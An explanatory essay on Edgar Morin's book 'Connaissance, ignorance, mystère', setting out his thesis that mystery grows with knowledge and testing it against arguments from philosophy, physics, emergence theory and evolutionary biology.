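# Edgar Morin's "Connaissance, ignorance, mystère" on the limits of scientific knowledge

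## What is the book, and what does it set out to show?

*Connaissance, ignorance, mystère* ("Knowledge, Ignorance, Mystery") is a short book on the limits of scientific knowledge by the French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin. Morin argues that knowledge and ignorance grow together, and that science reveals some mysteries that more science will not resolve. He applies this argument to physics, cosmology, biology and the study of the mind, then turns to the future of the human species. He was 95 when the book came out in 2017, and he wrote it partly as a comment on his earlier work.

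### Morin and complex thought

Morin was born Edgar Nahoum in Paris in 1921. He got his surname in the wartime Resistance, when a comrade misheard his chosen pseudonym, Magnin, according to the tribute France's Ministère de la Culture issued on his death. In 1950 he joined the CNRS, France's national research body, where he made his career. He had no doctorate, but the CNRS accepted *L'Homme et la mort* (1951), his study of how people face death, as the equivalent of one. It classed him as a sociologist and otherwise left him alone, so he studied cinema, a changing town in Brittany and an antisemitic rumour in Orléans, as CNRS News' *The long intellectual journey of Edgar Morin* (2021) recounts. His main work is *La Méthode*, six volumes published between 1977 and 2004 and totalling some 2,500 pages. He died on 29 May 2026, aged 104, as Boursorama's *Mort d'Edgar Morin, monument centenaire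 de la vie intellectuelle française* (2026) reported the next day. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales (2026), in *Biography Edgar Morin*, give the date as 29 June, which must be a mistake, since they deposited their paper on 4 June.

*La Méthode* sets out what Morin calls complex thought, a method of linking what the academic disciplines separate and of keeping opposed ideas, such as order and disorder, where an explanation needs both. His plainest example, in the CNRS News interview *Edgar Morin* (2019), is a living organism. It consists entirely of molecules, yet it reproduces itself, repairs itself and takes in information about its surroundings, and no molecule does any of that alone. Morin calls it emergence when a whole gains properties that its parts lack. He took the concept from systems theory, which he discovered during a stay in California in 1969, according to *« Le goût vif de l'univers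 » d'Edgar Morin*, an essay by Pascal Roggero, a scholar who knew him. The organism also shows why Morin wants to keep opposites together. It is autonomous because it keeps itself going, but it can do so only by feeding on its environment, so a biologist who ignored that dependence would misunderstand the autonomy too.

Few biologists would dispute that an organism has properties its individual molecules lack, such as the ability to reproduce, but what follows from this is disputed. Morin rejects reductionism, which explains a whole entirely by the properties of its parts. A reductionist can agree that no single molecule reproduces itself and still hold that enough chemistry will explain how a great many of them do so together. The example therefore doesn't settle whether an organism's new properties can be explained by those of its parts.

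Morin wrote *Connaissance, ignorance, mystère* about the limits of the method he had worked on for some thirty years. He told a CNRS interviewer that he had published it to show that complex thought is only the best approximation to a final and complete conception of the universe. When the interviewer asked whether that made him a sceptic, someone who believes that no truth can ever be attained, Morin replied, almost indignantly, that he had not written six volumes to reach that conclusion. In his view, knowledge that makes us aware of our ignorance is still valuable because it brings us closer to "the mystery of reality".

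### The book and its plan

Fayard published the book in Paris in March 2017. The reading list at the end of *Edgar Morin ou l'éloge de la pensée complexe*, the French original of the CNRS Le journal interview, gives its series as "Essais" and its length as 192 pages. An Italian translation followed in 2018 and a Brazilian one in 2020. There seems to be no English translation. The English version of the interview keeps the French title, followed by a gloss in brackets. The Brazilian publisher's online shop lists Morin (2020) under the English title *Knowledge, ignorance, mystery*, but the volume on sale is Clóvis Marques's Portuguese translation.

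The Italian edition has eight chapters between a prelude and a finale, according to the table of contents that the bookseller IBS reproduces. The fullest guide to what Morin argues in them is da Silva's (2020) review, *Conhecer implica admitir o desconhecido*, which is organized by theme and doesn't match the themes to chapters.

The prelude and the first chapter, "Ignorant knowledge", are about knowledge itself. Morin states his thesis there and asks whether people whose knowledge will always be incomplete can still pick out the essential pieces and connect them (p. 16, quoted in Malavasi, 2021, *Connaissance Ignorance Mystère. L'educazione, apprendre à vivre*). His view that our ideas of the world are translations of it, never reflections, belongs to the next chapter, "Reality". These translations have all the limits of the language, instruments and observations that went into them.

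In "Our universe", Morin describes a cosmos that has no creator and produced itself through an interplay of order, disorder, interaction and organisation. He holds that every human being carries the history of the cosmos inside. "Life, revolution in evolution" describes how living things break with the physical and chemical world while still depending on it. They live by fighting death, often by killing, but eventually die. "Living creativity" extends the idea of creation to nature at large. Morin finds in evolution an inventiveness that he thinks adaptation by natural selection does not explain.

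The last three chapters are about people. The title "The human unknown to itself" fits da Silva's account of a human being who is both reasonable and mad, who possesses ideas and is possessed by them, and whose conduct no one can fully predict. In "The brain and the mind", Morin compares the brain, which works with electrochemical signals, with the mind, which works with words and sentences, and he neither reduces one to the other nor separates them. He calls a future in which technology has taken human beings beyond their present condition "Post-humanity". The finale moves far from the limits of science. As Malavasi describes it, love, joy and an awakened consciousness offer us the chance of union with something sublime and unnameable that exceeds us.

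Morin makes his general case briefly and early, then spends most of the book on specific cases, and his thesis depends on whether it holds in them. In the Italian edition, "Ignorant knowledge" takes eight pages and "The brain and the mind" takes thirty-six, about a quarter of the book.

### The thesis, and the view it opposes

Morin states the book's thesis on p. 15, in a sentence that Roggero quotes in full. He writes that he lives more and more with a sense of "the unknown in the known, the enigma in the banal, mystery in all things", and that mystery advances wherever knowledge advances.

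Morin writes this as a confession of an awareness and a feeling, and nobody can refute a feeling. But his last point, that mystery advances along with knowledge, is a claim about the world and could be false. He evidently means it as one, since on p. 22 he writes of the "inseparability" of knowledge, ignorance and mystery without mentioning his own feelings. A reader may share the feeling without accepting the claim, or the reverse.

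The opposing view is scientism, the belief that science can in principle explain everything worth explaining. Roggero illustrates it with the French chemist Marcellin Berthelot, who wrote in 1885, in the preface to a history of the origins of alchemy, that "the world is today without mystery". Berthelot added that the rational outlook claims to illuminate and understand everything, and that it extends its determinism even to the moral world. Determinism is the thesis that the present state of the world and its laws fix every later state, so applying it to morals would cover human choices too. The quotation comes from Roggero, not from Morin's book, but Roggero read it aloud at a public meeting in Poitiers in 2004, with Morin beside him in the same workshop. Morin thought Roggero was endorsing it and showed deep, almost offended disapproval until Roggero made clear that he disagreed with Berthelot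 too.

Berthelot is easy to refute because he claimed that mystery had already gone in 1885, before anyone had discovered radioactivity, the atomic nucleus or the expansion of the universe. But physicists went on to explain much of what he did not know, so his mistake does not show that anything must remain unexplained. A more careful believer in scientism would claim only that science can eventually explain everything worth explaining. Morin has to refute that claim, and Berthelot's mistake gives him little help.

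### Unknown, unknowable, mystery

Much depends here on distinguishing three words that people often use interchangeably. The unknown is what we don't know yet but could learn. The far side of the Moon was unknown until a spacecraft photographed it in 1959. The unknowable is what no human inquiry could ever discover. How many leaves fell in a particular forest on a particular day ten thousand years ago is probably an example, since there is no record of the number.

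Roggero distinguishes the unknown from the unknowable in two short sentences, and complains that science works on the first while too often ignoring the second. He makes the distinction in his own voice and cites no page of Morin for it, though he does for many other points, so it should count as his gloss on the 2017 book. The idea is not foreign to Morin, however. In da Silva's paraphrase of the book, the universe passes on "unknowables" to the living beings in it, but the word appears in a list with chance and infinity, and da Silva does not separate what cannot be known from what is not yet known. In the CNRS interview, Morin himself says that we will never have an exhaustive grasp of everything, which rules out complete knowledge but does not identify any particular thing as unknowable.

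Mystery is Morin's own word and the hardest of the three to define. He uses it for what stays unexplained both within what we know and beyond it. It cannot simply mean the unknowable in the sense above, because nobody would call the number of those leaves a mystery, even though no one will ever count them. Morin also finds mystery in things we know well, which is the point of "the enigma in the banal".

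It is not a name for God either. Morin described himself to the CNRS interviewer as a "radical unbeliever". Roggero contrasts him with the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who would explain the creativity of living things as the design of a creator God, and places him nearer to Spinoza, who identified God with nature. On p. 93 of the book Morin locates creativity "at the heart of living nature", with no designer behind it. He therefore leaves gaps in scientific explanation open, rather than treating them as evidence for a maker, as religious arguments from scientific ignorance usually do.

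Whether mystery has to be permanent remains unclear. Roggero leans towards saying that it does. He argues that every theory rests on foundations it must accept because it cannot prove them, and he thinks that admitting this means admitting mystery. Da Silva gives a different reason, which is that telescopes, space probes and particle accelerators have not resolved the unknowns about the universe. He concludes that these unknowns are structural. That inference is weak, because a new instrument can answer a question that all earlier ones could not. Telescopes on Earth could not show the far side of the Moon for three and a half centuries, and then a space probe photographed it.

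Morin's thesis can be taken in a mild sense or a strong one. If mystery covers only what science has not explained, Morin is surely right that there is plenty of it, and a careful believer in scientism can agree. If it covers what science could never explain, the believer must disagree, and Morin needs either a general argument about knowledge or a separate argument for each case.

### Reception

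The reviewers have not pressed Morin on this. Da Silva reviewed the Brazilian translation for a religious studies journal in 2020, and again for a sociology journal in *Conhecimento é saber que sempre haverá mais para descobrir* (da Silva, 2022). Much of the second review repeats the first, so the two amount to one opinion. Da Silva, who belongs to a Brazilian research group on complexity, calls Morin bold, sophisticated and original, and recommends the book to lay readers and to academics new to complex thought. The closest he comes to criticism is remarking that Morin expects readers to know the background already, which is slightly at odds with recommending the book to these readers.

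Malavasi, a professor of education in Italy, uses the three nouns of Morin's title to frame a theory of education in which learning to live means learning to face uncertainty. He says at the outset that he does not aim to read Morin's text critically. His article is good evidence that educationists can use the book, but it is no evidence that the book's argument is sound. Roggero's essay is openly a tribute.

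No critical review has come to light, but physicists and biologists may have overlooked a short essay written for general readers late in Morin's career, rather than accepted its argument. Leonardo Rodriguez Zoya, who teaches research methodology at the University of Buenos Aires, has complained about how Morin's admirers treat his work in general. He told CNRS News in 2021 that they should criticise Morin's ideas to advance them, but that this is difficult because "we tend to see him first as a friend rather than a thinker".

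## Why would more knowledge bring more ignorance?

To show that mystery is permanent, Morin needs a reason why learning should leave us with more ignorance, or at least with ignorance that no amount of learning can remove. A list of things science has yet to explain is not enough. He and his commentators offer four reasons, often together: answers raise new questions, the boundary between the known and the unknown grows as knowledge does, knowledge has no final foundation, and specialists lose sight of the whole. These are separate arguments that support different conclusions.

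### New answers raise new questions

The Brazilian publisher's description of Morin's book quotes the German Romantic writer Friedrich Schlegel: "He who increases his knowledge increases his ignorance". The source is probably number 267 of the fragments that Schlegel and his friends published in 1798 in their journal, the *Athenaeum*. It is unsigned in the text on the German study site Lernhelfer, which points to Friedrich as the author, because fragments by his brother August Wilhelm, Novalis and Schleiermacher carry their authors' names there. He writes that ignorance increases to the same degree as knowledge, but then corrects himself: "or rather the knowledge of ignorance".

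The publisher leaves out the correction, which makes a large difference. If a scan shows an unexplained shadow on a patient's lung, it makes her aware of something she doesn't know, but it did not cause the shadow.

Morin's wording is ambiguous in the same way. He tells CNRS Le journal that the further we advance in knowledge, the more we "discover a new ignorance". In the English version in CNRS News, we only realise how ignorant we are, which is Schlegel's correction. The French can also be read that way, since people can only discover what is already there.

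New knowledge also makes new questions possible. According to the essay *Wanting to know what cannot be known*, a person must know that she doesn't know something before she can want to know it. So asking a question requires some prior knowledge. Nobody in 1890 could wonder what held the atomic nucleus together, because nobody knew that atoms had one. After Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus in 1911, physicists could ask why its positive charge did not blow it apart. The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher turned this into a principle, which he credited to Kant, that every answer to a scientific question raises further questions. This would mean that science will never run out of questions.

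Rescher noted that there could always be unanswered questions even if every question eventually gets answered. A hotel can be full every night of the year although no guest stays longer than a week. Likewise, physicists could answer every question within fifty years of asking it and still always have more to answer. Rescher's principle therefore gives Morin a reason to expect endless unknowns, but not to conclude that anything is unknowable. The principle also may not apply to every subject. Geographers, for example, have found all the continents and don't expect to discover more.

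Using knowledge to make new things can increase our ignorance, not just our awareness of it. Industrial chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930, and nobody realised until 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. This ignorance was new, since in 1900 there was no such damage to know about. Morin needs examples like this, although this ignorance too eventually ended.

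### The sphere of knowledge

Roggero instead compares knowledge to a sphere whose surface touches what it does not contain, so that as the sphere grows, it has more contact with the unknown. He credits the image to Pascal without giving a reference, and the credit looks wrong. The famous sphere in Pascal's *Pensées* is nature, with its centre everywhere and its circumference nowhere. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *First Principles* (1862), compared science to a growing sphere in ever wider contact with the "nescience" around it. Pascal does come near the idea elsewhere in the *Pensées*, without a sphere, when he describes knowledge of ignorance, as Schlegel would well over a century later. He writes that great minds who have covered everything people can know find that they know nothing, and so return to the ignorance they started from, except that it is now a learned ignorance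 of which they are aware.

If we picture knowledge as a sphere, its volume stands for what we know and its surface for the open questions at the edge. A sphere of radius *r* has a volume of (4/3)π*r*³ and a surface area of 4π*r*², so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by eight but the surface by only four. We then have eight times as much knowledge and four times as many open questions, which is half as many questions for each thing we know. Roggero writes that ignorance, or the awareness of the unknown, grows in the same proportions as knowledge. In the sphere he describes, it grows more slowly, since doubling the volume adds only about 59 per cent to the surface.

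The sphere's surface also doesn't measure how much lies outside it. If everything there is to know fills a finite space, the unknown shrinks by as much as the sphere grows. If the space is infinite, the unknown stays infinite however large the sphere becomes. The unknown does not grow in either case, and the image includes no region that the sphere could never reach.

For contact with the unknown to keep pace with knowledge, knowledge would need a shape other than a single growing ball. Eight separate balls of radius 1 have the same total volume as one ball of radius 2, but twice the surface. If knowledge grew by adding balls of the same size, its surface would grow in proportion to its volume. This is a reasonable picture of modern science, with its thousands of specialisms. But much of the surface would then face the gaps between the balls, and joining them would reduce it. Morin might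 like this, because he recommends linking separate fields of knowledge. It would also mean that people could repair some of the ignorance that comes with knowledge.

### Translation and foundations

Morin's claim that all knowledge is translation is about the nature of knowledge, regardless of how much we have. In *Éduquer pour l'ère planétaire*, a lecture he gave in Lyon in 2004, he told his audience that not even the simplest perception is a photograph of reality. As an example, he said that the people in the front rows were much larger on his retina than the people at the back.

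The example is good, but it also helps his opponents. A listener twenty metres away casts an image on a lecturer's retina a tenth as tall as one two metres away, but the lecturer doesn't think the farther listener is smaller, because the brain allows for distance. Anyone who doubts this can check with a tape measure. We can get the truth from a distorted translation if we understand the distortion. Morin could answer that the tape measure only supplies another translation, and that nobody can compare any of these translations with reality itself, as a reader of Dostoevsky in French can learn Russian and check the original. He would be right, but eyes and tape measures work so differently that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. We might still be wrong, as Morin rightly insists. But to show that something is unknowable, he would have to find a feature of reality that every possible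 translation loses.

Morin goes further on p. 24, writing of a "crisis of the foundations of scientific knowledge". In a note to Gosselin's *La ciencia según Edgar Morin y la desacralización de la razón* (2022), the translator, José Luis Solana Ruiz, reports that on pp. 24–25 Morin sees the limits of rationality as leading to mystery. Roggero illustrates the crisis with Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

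The German philosopher Hans Albert named a trilemma after Baron Münchhausen in 1968. Someone who wants to prove a belief must give a reason for it, then a reason for that reason, and so on. The reasons either go on forever, come round in a circle, or stop at something the person assumes without proof.

Early users of thermometers faced this problem. They assumed that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but to check this they had to measure the temperature some other way. An alcohol thermometer would work if alcohol expands evenly, but checking that would require a third thermometer, and checking the third would require a fourth. They could also test mercury and alcohol against each other, which would be circular, or declare mercury the standard without testing it. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault instead examined which kind of thermometer gave consistent readings from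 one specimen to the next. Air thermometers did so over a wide range, while mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Consistent readings can still be wrong, and Regnault made assumptions of his own, but he did learn something about mercury thermometers, and nobody now considers the boiling point of water a mystery.

So the trilemma rules out proof that assumes nothing. It doesn't make any particular fact unknowable, unless knowledge requires such proof, and by that standard we don't even know the boiling point of water. Kurt Gödel's theorem, which Gosselin recalls Morin using in his 1982 book *Science avec conscience*, doesn't make any particular fact unknowable either. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with definite rules and enough arithmetic contains a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. But mathematicians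 can settle that statement in a stronger system, which will have an undecided statement of its own. The theorem does not show that any truth is beyond all such systems.

Roggero thinks that unproved foundations oblige us to accept mystery, but not relativism. If so, there is mystery beneath everything we know, including why water boils. Morin would probably agree, since he finds mystery "in all things". But this mystery doesn't grow with knowledge. Euclid had to assume his axioms, and a physicist today is in the same position. The trilemma therefore supports only a permanent mystery that stays the same size. Rescher's principle does imply an endless supply of new questions, but scientists may be able to answer every one of them. Morin writes on p. 15 that mystery advances wherever knowledge advances, and he means a mystery that science will never remove. His claim requires a mystery that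 is both growing and permanent.

### Specialists and the whole

As collective knowledge grows, each individual is also ignorant of a larger share of it. Roggero reports that researchers published 1.75 million scientific papers in 2008 and 2.5 million in 2018. Someone who read one paper every working day, or about 250 a year, would have read one in 7,000 of the papers published in 2008 and one in 10,000 of those published in 2018.

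Her ignorance has grown, but other people know what is in the papers she missed. Counting papers also exaggerates the problem, because many repeat or correct one another, and a good theory can replace many separate findings. A student who has learned Newton's law of gravitation needn't learn the paths of cannonballs, comets and moons one by one. Roggero uses the figures to make a different point, that all this growth has failed to give people a picture of the world that makes sense to them.

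That is closer to Morin's own complaint. On p. 16, as Malavasi quotes him, he wants people to link what is essential so that they can deal with "fundamental and global problems". Fewer papers would not satisfy him if they were still unconnected. Heraclitus, whose heir Morin claims to be, held that much learning does not teach reason. Schlegel repeated this in another *Athenaeum* fragment, but added that his contemporaries had more need to be reminded that reason alone doesn't make anyone learned. A person needs some pieces of knowledge before linking them.

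Morin gives CNRS Le journal an example of how linking a fact to its context can add to its meaning. A thesis on the staff of French ministers described how they stamped urgent files with a U. Later they needed TU, for *très urgent*, and then TTU. Morin takes this amusing detail about officials as a sign of the growing pressure of time in our whole civilisation.

He blames schools for the lack of such links. Ardoino, Morin and colleagues (2020), in *Entretien sur l'éducation*, discuss how teachers separate history from geography, although geography is the history of the Earth and history always happens somewhere. Specialisation then reinforces these divisions up to university. In *Réforme de la pensée et éducation au 21ème siècle*, Morin sees a contradiction between increasingly global problems and increasingly fragmented knowledge. He quotes Pascal there, who held that we cannot know the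 parts without the whole or the whole without the parts. This makes more sense as advice to go back and forth between the two than as a strict rule, which would prevent anyone from starting. We go back and forth in this way when we guess the meaning of a foreign sentence from a few words and then use the sentence to correct our guesses.

Morin (2013) makes this argument most harshly in a political article, *Será necessário desconfiar ainda mais da douta ignorância dos experts*, where he argues that unconnected knowledge produces a new "learned ignorance" among the experts who advise politicians. For Pascal and Nicholas of Cusa, the fifteenth-century cardinal who made the phrase famous, learned ignorance was a wise person's awareness of not knowing. Morin's experts, by contrast, know a great deal but do not notice what they are missing.

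Schlegel's correction can't weaken this claim, because this sort of ignorance could spread without anyone noticing. But Morin's evidence for the claim is thin. The errors he lists include those that led France to defeat in 1940, Stalin's trust in Hitler, and the beliefs that industrial society would progress forever and that economic crises were over. Stalin was not a narrow specialist. The belief about economic crises may fit, but Morin doesn't show that broader knowledge would have prevented even that error. He also doesn't consider in the article how much we know only because of specialists. He was fairer in *La Méthode*, where Gosselin reports that he called one type of reduction "absolutely necessary" and objected only to claims that it explained everything.

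### Is Morin a sceptic?

Morin holds that knowledge is translation, lacks foundations and leads to ignorance. When the CNRS interviewer suggested that this meant giving up on truth, Morin denied it and added that knowing about uncertainty is not scepticism. He compared his position to chaos theory, in which some processes are unpredictable even though the system is deterministic.

Morin's thesis about ignorance requires a good deal of knowledge to be genuine. He can say that Rutherford's discovery uncovered new questions because he accepts that Rutherford discovered something, which a sceptic who denies that anyone can attain truth would not grant. Chaos theory is a fair comparison because it also depends on genuine knowledge, in the form of exact results that mathematicians have proved about what nobody can predict.

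Morin says that we will never know everything, which makes it harder for him to justify calling complex thought the best approximation to a complete conception of the universe. He doesn't need the complete conception to compare approximations. Astronomers could see that Kepler's ellipses fitted the observed positions of Mars better than the older circles did, even without a final theory of anything. But they had observations for which ellipses and circles gave different results, and Morin offers the interviewer no comparable test between complex thought and its rivals.

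Morin does not reject reason either. In *Contre l'intelligence aveugle*, a review of Morin's *Introduction à la pensée complexe*, Dagorn (2005) quotes the book's opening complaint that error, ignorance and blindness advance everywhere along with our knowledge. The complaint reminds Dagorn of Adorno and Horkheimer, the Frankfurt School philosophers who concluded in 1944 that reason is totalitarian. But he points out that Morin draws the opposite conclusion, that people need to become radically aware of these errors.

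### Two critics of *La Méthode*

The most searching criticisms of Morin's theory of knowledge concern *La Méthode* and other early works, and predate the 2017 book by decades. The sociologist Gabriel Gosselin published his in a 1987 article, and the Swedish historian of ideas Bosse Holmqvist published his in a 1993 book. The Spanish journal *Gazeta de Antropología* published translations of Gosselin's article and Holmqvist's summary in 2022, in an issue for Morin's centenary.

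Gosselin mostly agrees with Morin. In *La Méthode*, Morin attacks "closed reason", which assumes that reality fits our rational systems perfectly and dismisses whatever does not fit. He wants an open reason that works with uncertainty and doubts itself. Gosselin argues that people close reason by making it sacred, and he speaks of a religion of science. He therefore wants to desacralise reason, which means opening it to mystery and asking scientists to account for the powers they serve. He thinks the change of word matters because it brings in ethics. People who stop worshipping one thing will soon worship another unless they ask what their new faith rests on.

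Morin had already made much of this argument, and Gosselin himself quotes him on the deification of reason. But the best reply to Gosselin is that he describes an attitude without refuting a belief. A chemist may treat science as sacred and still be right that chemistry can explain how cells divide. A careful believer in scientism doesn't have to hold anything sacred. She can expect science to explain everything worth explaining, and give up that belief if the evidence goes against it.

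Holmqvist (2022), in *¿Una nueva ciencia?*, is more critical of Morin. As a contextualist, he holds that facts depend on the assumptions and social groups of those who establish them, and that strict objectivity is impossible. Morin says similar things, but Holmqvist finds that he doesn't apply them consistently. In the first four volumes of *La Méthode*, Morin calls science partial and subjective, then builds on the results of biology and information theory as if they were neutral. He wants a position between objectivism and subjectivism but alternates between the two, more often ending up with objectivism. Morin also hopes that thinkers can overcome their hidden assumptions by making them explicit, but Holmqvist points out that knowing about a bias doesn't remove it.

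Morin's best defence comes from Holmqvist's own introduction. There, Holmqvist denies that people can construct knowledge however they like, because an outside world always resists it and limits what they can construct. If so, some theories withstand that resistance better than others, and Morin can rely on those without claiming to have no standpoint of his own. Similarly, one translation can be more accurate than another even though every translator has a native language and a period style.

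This defence does not cover Morin's choice of sciences. He attributes determinism and parts of genetics to industrial society's wish to control things, but he never looks for a social explanation of the theories of self-organisation that he admires. Holmqvist suggests that Morin's opposition to totalitarianism may have contributed to this admiration, since a self-organising system needs no dictator. That wouldn't make the theories false, but if social origins count against genetics, they should count against self-organisation as well.

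## Which mysteries does the book find in nature and the mind, and are they permanent?

Near the end of the book, Morin compares knowledge to a match struck in the dark, which lights a small space and also reveals the enormous darkness around it (p. 145 of the Italian edition, quoted in Morelli 2018, *Edgar Morin. Eppur si crea*). The comparison doesn't show whether the mysteries are permanent, because a brighter light might reveal the rest. Morin's general arguments don't settle this either, so he needs at least one example of a mystery that no further knowledge could resolve.

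A question Morin raises may concern something merely unknown or something unknowable. It may also be badly posed, like "What lies north of the North Pole?", which has no answer because it falsely assumes that somewhere is farther north.

### What is reality?

Morin wants us to stop treating reality as "a clear and distinct notion" (p. 20 of the Italian edition). He credits physics with showing that the world we perceive is only one level of reality. In *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, a lecture at Cerisy-la-Salle, Morin (2005) placed our everyday reality between the particles of quantum physics and the vast space-time of Einstein's theory. He said that physicists were beginning to explain how the quantum world gives rise to ours, but that a "logical and conceptual hiatus" remained.

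He had decoherence in mind. A quantum particle can be in a combination of states, such as being both here and there. When it interacts with air and light, the signs of this combination spread into the surroundings, where nobody can detect them in practice. Decoherence explains why chairs don't behave like electrons, but not why we find a chair in one particular place. Physicists have several rival theories about that. Some predict small effects, and experimenters looking for them have already ruled out a few versions. Others, such as David Bohm's 1952 theory, make the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics for every experiment that physicists know how to do. If the predictions match for every possible experiment, physicists can never test which theory is right. This is a better reason to think the mystery is permanent than any that Morelli or da Silva reports from Morin's chapter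 on reality.

Morin says that for human beings the hard core of reality is affectivity, meaning our capacity to feel (p. 27 of the Italian edition). A person in pain can't doubt that the pain is real, but she can be certain of this without knowing what pain is, or what anything else is. The question of what reality is apart from every human translation of it may be badly posed, because any answer would have to use words, concepts or measurements, which the question rules out.

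### Weak and strong emergence

According to Morelli, one of the book's main ideas is that our reality is emergent. Morin defines emergence, on p. 30 of the Italian edition and elsewhere, by the new properties of an organised whole. The philosopher David Chalmers found this sort of definition too broad to be interesting, and points out in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) that filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of properties that their parts lack.

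In his 2005 lecture Morin made a stronger claim, that nobody can deduce an emergent property from the qualities of the parts. His first example was the water molecule, which has properties that hydrogen and oxygen lack on their own. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a quality of the parts. Nobody could deduce much about water just from the behavior of the two separate gases. But if we also count the way nuclei and electrons act on one another, as reductionists always have, chemists can calculate the shape of the molecule, including the angle of about 104.5 degrees between its two bonds.

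Morin might reply that the chemists already knew they were looking for a molecule with a shape. The 2020 paper *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* raises this issue for emergence in general, where the question is whether we can deduce higher-level facts from lower-level ones alone, or only with the help of concepts we learned at the higher level. This is a good reason to keep chemistry as a separate subject, but it doesn't make the shape of water mysterious.

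Chalmers distinguishes weak from strong emergence. A property is weakly emergent if it is surprising given the laws that govern the parts, but deducible in principle from facts about the parts. It is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from those facts even in principle. Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines the weak kind more narrowly, as what one can derive from the parts only by simulating them step by step.

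Bedau's example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions. Although this rule determines everything the pattern does, nobody knew a simple way to work out whether it would grow for ever, so people had to run the game to find out. It settles down after 1,103 steps, apart from a few small patterns that keep travelling outwards.

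According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists who speak of emergence almost always mean the weak kind. *From the origin of life to pandemics* (2022) explains that the strong kind would require new fundamental laws of nature. Many philosophers reject strong emergence because of an argument by Jaegwon Kim: if the laws of physics already settle what every particle does, a strongly emergent property has nothing left to cause. *The problem of what exists* compares this argument to a proof of impossibility. Bedau calls strong emergence "one mystery which we don't need" and thinks that science has no use for it.

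Morin needs strong emergence to refute reductionism. A reductionist can accept any amount of weak emergence, since the parts still explain the whole. But even strong emergence would not make anything unknowable. Scientists could discover that a certain arrangement of matter always has a certain property, and state this as a law. They could not explain why the law holds, but that is true of any fundamental law.

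### A universe without a creator

Morin accepts what physicists have learned about the history of the universe, and likes to show how order and disorder combine in it. In the 2005 lecture his example was carbon, which forms in stars when three helium nuclei meet. He called their meeting an "absolute coincidence", after which the carbon had to form. Physicists have explained much of this coincidence. Two of the nuclei first join to make beryllium, which usually breaks up in less than a millionth of a billionth of a second, but in the dense centre of a star a third nucleus sometimes arrives in time. In 1953 Fred Hoyle worked out that stars could make enough carbon this way only if the carbon nucleus had a particular energy level, which experimenters then looked for and found.

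The origin of the universe is a harder case. Morin told CNRS News that it is contradictory to say, as astrophysicists do, that the universe emerged from the void. Like Heraclitus, he takes a contradiction as a sign that we have reached a fundamental problem. But the claim is contradictory only if "void" means absolute nothingness. The vacuum in physicists' theories obeys quantum laws and has fluctuating fields, so Morin's version of the question is badly posed.

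A better question is why there are any laws or fields at all. Physicists might explain the ones we know by deeper ones, but then we can ask why those exist. Every explanation appeals to something that exists, or at least to some law, so it seems none could explain why there is anything rather than nothing. This is a serious argument that the question is unanswerable in principle. Some philosophers reply that this question is badly posed too, since it assumes that nothingness would have been more natural and that only existence needs explaining.

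Morin's formula, a universe that produced itself, doesn't answer the question. In the 2005 lecture, he explained self-production as a loop in which reproduction produces people and continues only because people reproduce. Such a loop can keep a process going but doesn't explain how it began. On p. 43 of the Italian edition, he calls the creation of a world "diabolical" because he takes *diabolos* to mean what separates, and he adds that a force of union tempers it. This describes a cosmos that both scatters and gathers matter, but it gives no reason why cosmologists couldn't explain the scattering. In 2005 he also asked why there is organisation in the universe and said that we cannot answer, but he didn't explain why not.

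### The origin of life

On p. 70, in a passage Roggero quotes, Morin marvels at the "leap in complexity" with which life appeared. In the 2005 lecture he says the discovery of the structure of DNA showed that life consists of ordinary chemicals, with no vital force. He argues that since biologists have rejected vitalism, they should reject reductionism too. This seems backwards, since vitalists believed that chemistry could never account for life, and rejecting that belief helps the case for reductionism.

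Since then chemists have explained parts of the leap. In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce made pairs of RNA molecules that built copies of each other, doubling in number about every hour for as long as the experimenters supplied the pieces. In the same year John Sutherland's group made two of RNA's four building blocks from simple molecules, in conditions that could have existed on the early Earth. These molecules were not alive, and they were a long way from being a cell. But the work suggests that scientists can eventually explain how chemicals could become living things.

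We may never know exactly which chemicals gave rise to life, or where, because rocks from that time are rare and heat has altered most of them. But Morin is amazed that life could arise at all, and chemists could explain how that was possible without finding out where it happened.

### The origin of flight

Morin makes his most specific claim about nature in the pages on living creativity. He suggests that wings could have come from an "obscure" desire to fly, unconscious but deep, rather than from a basic need to move in order to survive (p. 91). He finds it implausible to reduce so many inventions to chance mutations alone, although chance may have played a part (p. 93, also quoted by Roggero). In 2005 he had said that neo-Darwinians stress chance because the words "invention" and "creation" frighten them.

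But Darwinians explain wings by selection as well as chance mutations. Mutations are random in the sense that they don't occur because an animal needs them, but selection isn't random, since animals with helpful mutations tend to leave more offspring. This makes wings far more likely than they would be by chance alone. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but a thief who hears a click whenever a dial is right needs at most a hundred tries. Selection works like the clicks, as long as each small step already helps the animal.

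Morin's doubt has some force when applied to that condition. The zoologist St George Mivart asked in 1871 what use the beginnings of a wing could have been. Darwin replied that an organ can serve one purpose first and another later, and fossils have since supported him. In 1996 palaeontologists in China named *Sinosauropteryx*, a dinosaur about a metre long with a coat of hair-like filaments and arms much too short for flying. Fucheng Zhang and colleagues found the remains of pigment in its filaments in 2010 and concluded that its tail had reddish-brown stripes. *Yutyrannus*, a relative of *Tyrannosaurus* that weighed over a tonne, also had filaments. *Caudipteryx* had true, vaned feathers on its arms, but the vanes were equally wide on both sides, while the flight feathers of flying birds are narrower at the front.

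None of these animals could fly, so their feathers must have had other uses, probably warmth and display. They also lived later than the earliest known birds, so they were not the ancestors of birds. But they belong to different branches of the dinosaur family, and the simplest explanation is that these branches inherited feathers from an ancestor that couldn't fly either.

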